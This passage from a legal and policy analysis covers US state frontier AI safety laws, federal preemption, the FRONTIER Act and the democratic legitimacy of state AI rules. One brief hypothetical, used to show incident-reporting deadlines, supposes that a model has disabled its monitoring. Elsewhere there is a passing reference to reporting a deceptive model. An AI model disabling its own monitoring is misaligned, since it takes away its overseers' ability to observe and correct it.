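xAI has also sued over two laws that regulate uses of AI. It challenged Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it had moved to join the case. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) calls this the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law.

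The Department based its challenge on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on free speech. It argued that Colorado violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In May 2026, before any ruling on the merits, Colorado replaced the law. The new version drops mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the change but did not start it. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) mentions efforts to amend and delay the law while it was still due to take effect in June.

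The Minnesota law bars websites and software developers from letting users make realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. xAI sued days before the law took effect on August 1, 2026, calling it an overbroad ban on speech. In September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it offers other courts little guidance on the free-speech claim.

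Neither suit bears much on the disclosure duties in the frontier laws. Minnesota restricts what a product may produce, and the Justice Department's argument against Colorado depends on discrimination, which the frontier laws do not address.

In Colorado, xAI made a broader claim, that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). If courts accepted this, a state that told a developer how to train a model, or forbade it to release one, would be restricting speech as well as business. The state could reply that it was regulating what the model can do, such as break into a power grid, and not any message it conveys. Colorado replaced its law before the court could decide the question. For now, the claim poses little threat to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which leave training and release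 decisions to developers, but it would be a serious obstacle to a ban on release like the one in SB 1047.

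## Who may override a state law

Congress could still preempt a state law that survives every constitutional challenge, and it can do so in three ways.

In express preemption, Congress overrides state law by saying so in a statute. When it deregulated the airlines in 1978, it forbade states to enact or enforce laws on airlines' prices, routes or services, so Ohio cannot cap the fare from Cleveland to Boston.

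Under conflict preemption, a federal law overrides a state law, even without a clause saying so, when nobody can obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, federal rules require the label on a generic drug to match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court therefore held that patients could not sue generic manufacturers under state law for failing to strengthen a warning that federal law did not let them change.

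Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. Nuclear safety is the usual example. A state may not set its own radiation standards for a power plant, although it may, for economic reasons, refuse to allow new plants.

None of these currently poses much threat to the frontier laws. No federal statute regulates frontier AI safety in any detail, and a developer can publish a framework or report an incident to Illinois without breaking federal law.

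When Congress legislates, it can choose between a floor and a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum must pay the higher amount. The rules for nutrition labels on packaged food are a ceiling, because a state may not require a label that differs from the federal one. A ceiling gives companies a single rule, but it stops a state from responding to a danger that Congress missed.

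### What a president can do without Congress

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. It does not mention presidential orders. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the convictions of some Mexican citizens, to comply with an international court's judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that he could not make the judgment binding on Texas by himself.

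A federal agency's regulations can displace state law, but only within the powers that Congress gave the agency. The Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favoring some websites, and barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The commission had disclaimed the authority to regulate broadband in this way, so it could not stop the states from doing so. An agency that wants to displace state AI laws without replacing them would face the same difficulty.

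A president still has some tools. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it will win only if the state's law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute. Agencies can attach conditions to federal grants where Congress has allowed it. The president can also propose or veto a bill.

### The attempts since 2025

The attempt with the strongest legal basis was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House included in a large budget bill in 2025. The Senate's version made the moratorium a funding condition. For ten years, a state that received certain money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program could not have enforced laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models. The exceptions were mainly for generally applicable laws and laws that made AI development easier. *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial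 Intelligence Policy*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, reproduces the text. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

As a statute, the House version could have displaced state laws directly, while the Senate version would have let a state keep its laws by turning down the money. Some opponents argued that a moratorium would be unconstitutional if it put no duties on developers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting, because Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to state legislatures. A moratorium without duties for developers would look a little like that law, but it would probably have survived, since the Court in *Murphy* approved of the airline statute, which it read as giving airlines a right to operate free of state rules.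 Congress could try to give developers a similar right.

With Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump tried to achieve some of what the Senate had refused. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main measures. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money beyond what they spend on building networks.

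A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 gave the administration's reasons, according to Notice & Comment: state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, companies were having to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, and the burden could make the country lose its race with China. The draft named California's disclosure requirements as an example. These are reasons for Congress to pass a national law, but they do not give the president power to make one. Four days after Trump signed the order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objected that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

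The funding condition is legally doubtful because Congress must state the conditions on its grants clearly, and it had just voted to remove a similar condition from a bill. That vote didn't change the broadband statute, so a court would have to decide what the statute already allowed. Even if the condition were valid, SB 53 would stay in force and California would lose some grant money.

Notice & Comment argues that courts should refuse to hear many suits in which the Justice Department's task force relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. Companies that have lost money usually bring those cases, and the federal government has rarely if ever done so. The Constitution gives power over interstate commerce to Congress, so letting the president enforce his own view of that power would shift authority from Congress to him. The argument is persuasive where Congress has considered preemption and rejected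 it, but it matters less when the Department joins a company's existing suit, as it did in Colorado.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that had no legal force. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, was more favorable, saying that it showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The administration has also lobbied state legislatures, and helped stop Utah's HB 286 with a letter.

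The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposed statement described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Any state law gives way where it conflicts with valid federal law, so the question is whether a law like Colorado's does conflict.

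EPIC's reply that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law" is a little too broad, because an agency can preempt state law by regulation when Congress has given it the power. But a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and courts don't have to agree. The FTC would also find it hard to extend its theory to the frontier laws, because publishing an accurate safety framework doesn't deceive anyone. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

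The Justice Department has since folded its AI task force into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which was created by an October 13, 2026, memorandum and announced on November 5. According to the National Law Review, the new body will coordinate the Department's civil suits over AI and its criminal cases, including those against foreign governments and fraudsters who misuse AI. The officials responsible for challenging state laws therefore now have other duties as well, but the reorganization doesn't give the Department any new grounds to sue.

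### From a three-year bar to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. This meant that Congress would adopt similar standards and let state attorneys general enforce them, though the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

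Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use the three-year freeze to challenge other state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Some conservatives also disliked the draft. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

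Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. It copies much of the state laws' structure. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish frameworks, register, and hire outside auditors every year.

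The bill goes beyond the state laws in several ways:

- A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.
- A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so a well-funded newcomer could not escape the heavier duties merely because its sales were small.
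- The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate, as well as whether they followed their own plans.
- The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Except for the whistleblower provisions, these duties are the bill's best answer to the charge that it merely removes state protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protections in the June draft, but Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

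### What Section 9(b) would displace

In exchange for the federal duties, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents to government. Other clauses would preserve generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on what AI a state government buys. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption.

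The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, SB 53 would survive. If it means obligations beyond those in the federal law, a state might keep a duty that matched the federal one. The sponsors intended neither result. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the summary is not part of the statute, so a judge who relied on the text alone would have to decide what "new" means.

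Section 9(b) also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects anyone, however small, who builds, trains or owns an AI model. Suppose a company trains a frontier model and has $600 million in annual revenue but has spent only $800 million on AI development over three years. Illinois would require it to hire an auditor, but the federal bill would not, and it would stop Illinois from doing so. The bill would also stop California from requiring smaller companies to publish their risk assessments.

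The timing would leave another gap. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. For some months, a company might not have to publish a framework under either state or federal law. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

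Some state duties would probably remain. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois fall outside the three areas because they govern how a company treats its employees. California's AB 2013 mostly requires disclosures unrelated to catastrophic risk. Read literally, the clause would even let states ban the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 proposed, because such a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. To challenge the ban, a developer would have to argue that it conflicted with the commerce secretary's power to suspend models, or rely on the dormant Commerce Clause.

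*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, also warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties on free-speech grounds, the preemption clause could stay in force without them. This is a real possibility because the First Amendment objections to SB 53 would apply equally to a federal copy of it, and courts usually keep the valid parts of a statute when they strike down others. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the preemption depend on the duties.

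### Trahan's change to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. According to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

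The Democratic majorities that take office in January make a floor more likely to pass the House, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. At a panel on December 1, EPIC's Butler said he did not expect a bill to become law within a year. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports Schruers's view that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". A floor would satisfy him only if states rarely added to it. Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own.

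Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, attacked the three-year freeze at the same event, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states handled issues like deepfakes and children's safety. That division would leave the subject of the frontier laws to the federal government, although Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill next session.

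### One incident under a federal rule

In the earlier example, a developer's engineers discover at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, that a model has disabled its monitoring. If a federal 72-hour reporting rule were already in force, the company would have to report to the Commerce Department by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The table shows what would happen to the state rules if courts read Section 9(b) as its sponsors intend.

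| State rule | Ceiling on incident reporting only | Ceiling in Section 9(b) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident report | Falls | Falls | Cannot extend the 72-hour deadline |
| Illinois's 72-hour incident report | Falls | Falls | Depends on how the law treats equal rules |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Stands | Falls | Stands if the federal law requires no audit; otherwise depends on a comparison |

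Under either ceiling, the company would send one report instead of four. California would lose its direct report, though under the FRONTIER Act its attorney general could choose to receive a copy of the federal one. A ceiling limited to incident reporting would leave the Illinois audit in place because an audit is a different subject. The reach of a preemption clause therefore depends on the subjects it lists.

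Trahan's change would reportedly make weaker state laws "give way" to a federal floor, which could mean two things. Under an ordinary floor, California's rule would remain law, and the company would still have to send the state a report by March 16. That would add a little paperwork without relaxing the federal deadline. But if the federal law canceled weaker state rules outright, California's Office of Emergency Services would receive no report unless someone forwarded the federal one.

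The Illinois audit requirement would clearly survive a federal floor that required only incident reports. If the federal law also required audits, as the FRONTIER Act does, someone would have to decide which requirement protected the public more.

### Judging which law is more protective

A 72-hour deadline is plainly shorter than a 15-day one, but audits are harder to compare. The yearly audit in the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act covers only compliance with the framework, so it is narrower than the Illinois audit, which also covers duties such as transparency reports. But the bill would also require a licensed organization to report at least every six months on whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate, which Illinois does not require.

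The answer may also depend on whether a court compares whole statutes or individual duties. If it compared whole statutes, it might find the federal law stronger and displace the entire Illinois law, including the audit. If it compared individual duties, Illinois could keep its wider compliance audit, while the largest developers also paid for the federal assessment. That would protect the public more, but companies would face the strictest version of each duty from any state, and the industry would still have the patchwork of state laws it wants Congress to remove.

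A stricter rule of the same kind may protect people less. A 12-hour reporting deadline might give officials an earlier warning, or it might take engineers away from containing the problem. A duty to publish security tests in full would give the public more information but might also help an attacker.

Federal health privacy rules, which let a state law stand if it is "more stringent", address the same difficulty by defining that phrase with a list of tests, such as whether the state law gives patients more access to their own records. Congress could similarly specify that shorter deadlines, wider definitions of an incident and additional audits count as more protective in AI laws. It could also have the Commerce Department decide disputes, although an administration hostile to state AI laws would then be judging them. If Congress said nothing, companies and states would have to litigate each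 comparison between state and federal law.

### State clauses that accept a federal rule

All three state laws allow a sufficiently strict federal rule to replace some state duties. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal rule, and a developer must then tell the office that it intends to follow that rule. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates California law, so the state gives up its separate deadline but keeps its power to enforce.

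These clauses are not preemption, because the state chooses to accept the federal rule and its legislature can withdraw that acceptance. They could still give developers much of what they want from a single national rule. In the example above, California could accept the federal 72-hour report in place of its own, removing the duplication even under a federal floor. The FRONTIER Act's incident rule should qualify easily, since its deadline is shorter than California's and it covers stolen weights before anyone is hurt.

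Illinois would be a harder case, because its clause requires the federal standard to include equivalent audits. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits are narrower, so developers would have to argue that the federal assessments for the largest companies make up the difference. Developers too small to be assessed would have a weaker argument. Congress could settle the matter by widening the federal compliance audit to cover everything the Illinois auditor must check.

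## The argument that state AI laws express democratic choice

Supporters of the frontier laws claim that the public chose them, which goes further than claiming that a court would uphold them. Dougherty reported that Governor Pritzker said "Illinois has chosen our path" when he signed SB 315. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, presented it as what New Yorkers want. Whether such claims hold depends on what a democratic choice requires.

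### What makes a law democratically legitimate

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), called a government legitimate if it is morally justified in making, applying and enforcing laws. In his view, a legitimate government must protect basic human rights and, where democracy is possible, be democratic. Otherwise some people would hold power over their equals.

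In *Democratic Legitimacy* (2009), Fabienne Peter argues that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair process in which people can deliberate as equals, so by this standard a law can be legitimate even if it is a mistake.

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studies the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in a decision, and output legitimacy comes from how well the decision serves them. Two of the three frontier laws are not yet in force, and nobody can yet show that California's has prevented a disaster, so the case for the laws currently rests almost entirely on input legitimacy.

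A law can be legal without being democratically legitimate. Tennessee did not redraw its legislative districts between 1901 and the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), although much of its population had moved to the cities. Courts enforced the state's statutes, but a vote in a small rural county counted for far more than a vote in Memphis. Courts can also strike down a law passed by ordinary democratic means, as the Supreme Court did in 1918 with the child labor law Congress had passed two years earlier.

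Popularity is also different from democratic legitimacy. In a 2024 California State Senate press release, Senator Wiener's office claimed that polls had shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" for SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. A legitimate law may also be bad policy. Forty-six states ratified the constitutional amendment that banned the sale of alcohol, and the country repealed it fourteen years after the ban began.

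### The argument in steps

The argument for the state laws runs roughly as follows:

1. Elected legislatures passed the laws by their ordinary procedures, and elected governors signed them.
2. The public wants rules of this kind.
3. Voters can reward or punish the politicians responsible, and a later legislature can change the law.
4. A state may try out new rules for its own people.
5. The laws therefore express a democratic choice, which courts, presidents and companies should respect unless the Constitution or Congress forbids it.

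On Peter's view, the argument depends mainly on its first and third steps. Legislatures pass hundreds of statutes a year that few voters have heard of, and people generally accept the authority of those statutes without polls about them. Adding the second step makes the argument more appealing, but it requires supporters to defend a claim that is harder to prove.

### How the legislatures voted

The recorded votes are lopsided. The California figures come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* and the Illinois figures from LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

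| Bill | Vote | Evidence of party support |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, early version | Senate 37–0, May 28, 2025 | All ten Republican senators voted yes |
| SB 53, final version | Assembly 59–7, September 12, 2025; Senate 29–8, September 13, 2025 | At least one Assembly Republican voted yes |
| RAISE Act, original version | Passed both houses; nearly unanimous in the Senate on June 12, 2025 | The Senate margin required many Republican votes |
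| SB 315 | Senate 52–5, May 21, 2026; House 110–0, May 27, 2026 | Both Republican leaders became sponsors |

The description of the New York Senate vote comes from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Democrats held less than two-thirds of the seats, so they could not have produced that margin alone.

The most lopsided votes in California and New York were for bills that differed greatly from the final laws. When the California Senate passed SB 53 without opposition in May 2025, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added the requirements that developers publish safety documents and report incidents. Eight senators voted against the final version. At least five of them had voted for the earlier bill, since only three had missed the May vote.

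Some Republicans continued to support the bill. Plural's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) lists nine Democrats and one Republican, Diane Dixon, voting for it in committee in July, with nobody against and three Republicans not voting. Dixon also voted for the final bill. The 59 votes in the Assembly were still a large majority of its 80 members, and California's representatives plainly chose the law. But the claim that they did so without disagreement is true only of the version with far fewer duties.

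New York legislators voted almost unanimously in June for a stricter bill that still included the ban on release. They later approved the amendment that removed the ban, so elected representatives did authorize the final law. But the June vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the final version.

Illinois has the clearest record of agreement between the parties. On May 13, 2026, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee that the state's frontier AI bill would let his next-door neighbor serve as an auditor, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Senators then added qualifications for auditors, and two weeks later Curran became a sponsor. House Republican leader Tony McCombie also sponsored the bill.

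The Illinois legislature also moved very fast. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the AI text on May 11 as an amendment to a bill from the previous year, and the House passed the amended bill sixteen days later. To meet that schedule, the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules. Critics could fairly ask how many of the 110 members who voted yes had studied a long technical bill. But opponents had been able to object publicly at two Senate committee hearings, and legislators could consult similar laws in two other states. The haste weakens the claim that the House deliberated carefully, but it doesn't make the vote irregular, since legislatures often pass major bills in the last days of a session.

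### What the polls show

Polls suggest that most Americans want the government to regulate AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed about 3,100 adults. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of this support may reflect concern about data breaches rather than AI safety. The question also referred to "the government" without specifying state or federal.

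A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies addressed the choice between state and federal rules more directly. In late 2025, voters opposed, by roughly three to one, a plan for Congress to block state AI laws. The institute, a conservative think tank, was campaigning against the plan, but the result is still good evidence that voters dislike blocking state laws without a federal replacement. It does not show that they prefer state rules to a strong national law, because a voter could oppose the plan and still want Congress to pass such a law.

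Poll results on SB 1047 depended heavily on how the question was worded. Wiener's office cited polls in which large majorities supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, published one in which more respondents were against the bill than for it. The chamber's question described fines on small start-ups and orders from state bureaucrats, while questions from the bill's supporters emphasized safety testing and disasters. Few respondents can have known much about the bill beforehand, so many were probably reacting to the pollster's description.

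Poll answers often depend on how the question is worded when an issue has low salience, meaning that people rarely think about it or vote on it. Someone who has followed abortion politics for thirty years will give much the same answer however a pollster phrases the question, but someone who first hears about frontier safety frameworks during a survey may agree with whichever consideration comes up first. A large majority can therefore be real but weakly held. It may shrink when opponents start advertising, and a legislator who ignores it may not lose votes over it.

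Anger about data centers is much more salient, but it is a different subject. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, describes their August 2026 poll of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults. Sixty-five percent opposed building data centers in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. Someone who opposes a data center out of worry about the water supply may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should report a deceptive model to the state within three days.

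According to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at the December 1 panel on preemption that public support for mandatory AI audits appears strong. It may be, but a legislature could not infer from general support who should choose the auditor or how much of the report to publish, so voters mostly have to trust their representatives on such details.

### What the 2026 elections show

In an NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, 23 percent of respondents called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for the House, and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy".

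That reading is too generous. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that the 56 percent total was the lowest of the five issues in the poll, compared with 90 percent for government corruption and 89 percent for the cost of living. Voters could call every issue a major factor without having to choose among them. Broadband Breakfast also describes the question as being about AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centers. The difference matters because a mandate to limit construction near people's homes would be quite different from a mandate to regulate how companies test their models.

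Other surveys had similar results. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most voters also thought AI did more harm than good, and these voters opposed having a data center nearby, so the two views are connected, though not identical. In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centers, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

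It is hard to tell how much data centers affected the election. The August survey found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats, even after adjusting for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But this does not show that data centers changed anyone's vote, because people who had soured on President Trump for other reasons may also have soured on projects he praised. The Texas governor's race is also weak evidence. Gina Hinojosa won after promising to halt data center construction, but her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already announced that the state would stop issuing permits. Voters were choosing between two candidates who both promised limits, in a year when Democrats gained across the country.

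The elections also came too early for voters to judge how the frontier laws work. Only California's was in force, and it had been for just ten months. Term limits prevented Newsom, who signed SB 53, from running for governor again.

Individual races can look more revealing. Assemblymember Alex Bores entered the 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* names him and Gounardes as sponsors of the RAISE Act. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee that had started with more than $100 million in commitments, named Bores as its first target. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

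A primary like this is a poor measure of public support for the RAISE Act, because only Democrats in one district are voting, and they have many other reasons to prefer one candidate for Congress. The spending may matter more to legislators elsewhere, who can see that sponsoring a safety bill can bring well-funded opponents into their next race. Elections hold legislators accountable to voters, but a large donor can also use them to discourage legislators from doing what those voters want.

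### The Utah bill that failed

Fiefia's experience in Utah is the best evidence that a Republican can champion such a law and survive politically. His HB 286 used much the same computing and revenue thresholds as the three enacted laws. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers that ran popular chatbots minors could use would also have had to publish plans for protecting children. The bill would have given employees who reported problems a right to sue.

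The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. The publication says the bill then died in the Senate, while Keith says Fiefia withdrew it.

In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary and won by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. Republican voters did not punish Fiefia for defying the White House. It is harder to say whether they rewarded him for it, because he had also written a law letting people move their data between social networks and had a background in the technology industry. The mood in Utah was also bad for incumbents. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, lost his primary that month after championing an enormous data center project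 near the Great Salt Lake. A poll asking McCay's former supporters why they had switched would be much better evidence than the margin.

The defeat of HB 286 was also a democratic decision, in a sense, because the White House persuaded Utah's elected legislators rather than overruling them. The Harvard Law Review essay on executive preemption argues that the executive branch lacks the "democratic legitimacy" to judge state AI laws invalid wholesale. But the president and vice president are the only officials whom the whole country elects. The better objection is that the president needed Congress, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state laws. A president needs no special authority to write to state legislators. If Fiefia reintroduces the bill next session, as he plans, Utah's senators can decide differently.

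### States as laboratories

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". The phrase comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, which the state could refuse if existing companies already met the need. A licensed company sued Liebmann, who had started a business without a license. The Supreme Court held that the law deprived him of liberty without due process.

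Brandeis dissented. He thought Oklahoma's legislators might have been wrong about how to regulate the ice business, but that judges should not stop them from finding out. He wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory "if its citizens choose" and try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". The Court later abandoned the majority's close review of business regulation, so the dissent has had much more influence than the decision.

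The comparison supports the AI laws in one way, because nobody knows the best way to regulate frontier developers and a state can try an approach while Congress remains divided. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this as the usual pattern, in which states act first and Congress standardizes the rules when it sees a need, and the FRONTIER Act already fits it.

The experiment is poorly designed for learning, however, because the three states have adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine calls the same core regulatory template. The main exception is the Illinois audit. Comparing Illinois with California from 2028 would reveal little about whether audits work, because the same dozen or so companies operate in both states. If an auditor working under Illinois law persuades Anthropic to fix its internal controls, Californians benefit too, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Researchers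 could compare each company's conduct before and after its first audit, though models and safety practices will also have changed by then.

Years without a catastrophe might mean that a state's AI law worked, or that the risk was always small. Legislators will therefore have to judge the law by earlier signs, such as whether auditors find violations that the published documents did not reveal, or whether an incident report leads officials to warn anyone. They could then revise the law, as Colorado did with its first AI statute.

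Brandeis's second condition is harder to meet. Shaw Local reports that Illinois legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard, at the urging of industry lobbyists. A legislature that hopes to set rules for the whole country cannot also defend them as a local trial, and the people of other states have reason to object.

### How companies shaped the laws

Critics might also say that if companies shaped the state laws through lobbying, the laws express the companies' choice and not the public's. Pritzker said at the signing that many in Congress are "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, but representatives of Anthropic, which would have to obey the law, also attended the ceremony.

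OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Google, xAI and Meta did not respond to requests for comment. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the audits. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. That complaint was weak, because the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. He also complained that Illinois was departing from an understanding that three states would follow the same framework.

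The amendments responded to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. They clarified who could serve as an auditor, protected companies' confidential information, and postponed the audits until 2028. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that they also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens, which developers would welcome. But the amendments also required large developers to register and pay for the law's administration. The news reports do not identify which group requested each change, so it is hard to say how much Anthropic gained.

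In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning developers' "voluntary commitments" into law. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. A company loses little by supporting a law that requires what it already does, and it gains if competitors must do the same.

An earlier version of the bill, collected with the others in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have made large developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires them to describe how they "approach" the subjects in their frameworks. Legislators also dropped the outside audits and the attorney general's power to update a key definition. They limited the whistleblower protections, which had covered employees in general, to those who work on safety risks. But they added confidential reports on the internal use of models and extended some duties to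 smaller frontier developers. This looks like bargaining in which both sides gave something up, although developers probably gained more.

Advocates lobbied as well. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the advocacy group Economic Security California Action as a source of SB 53. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) called the passage of the RAISE Act a win for the AI safety movement.

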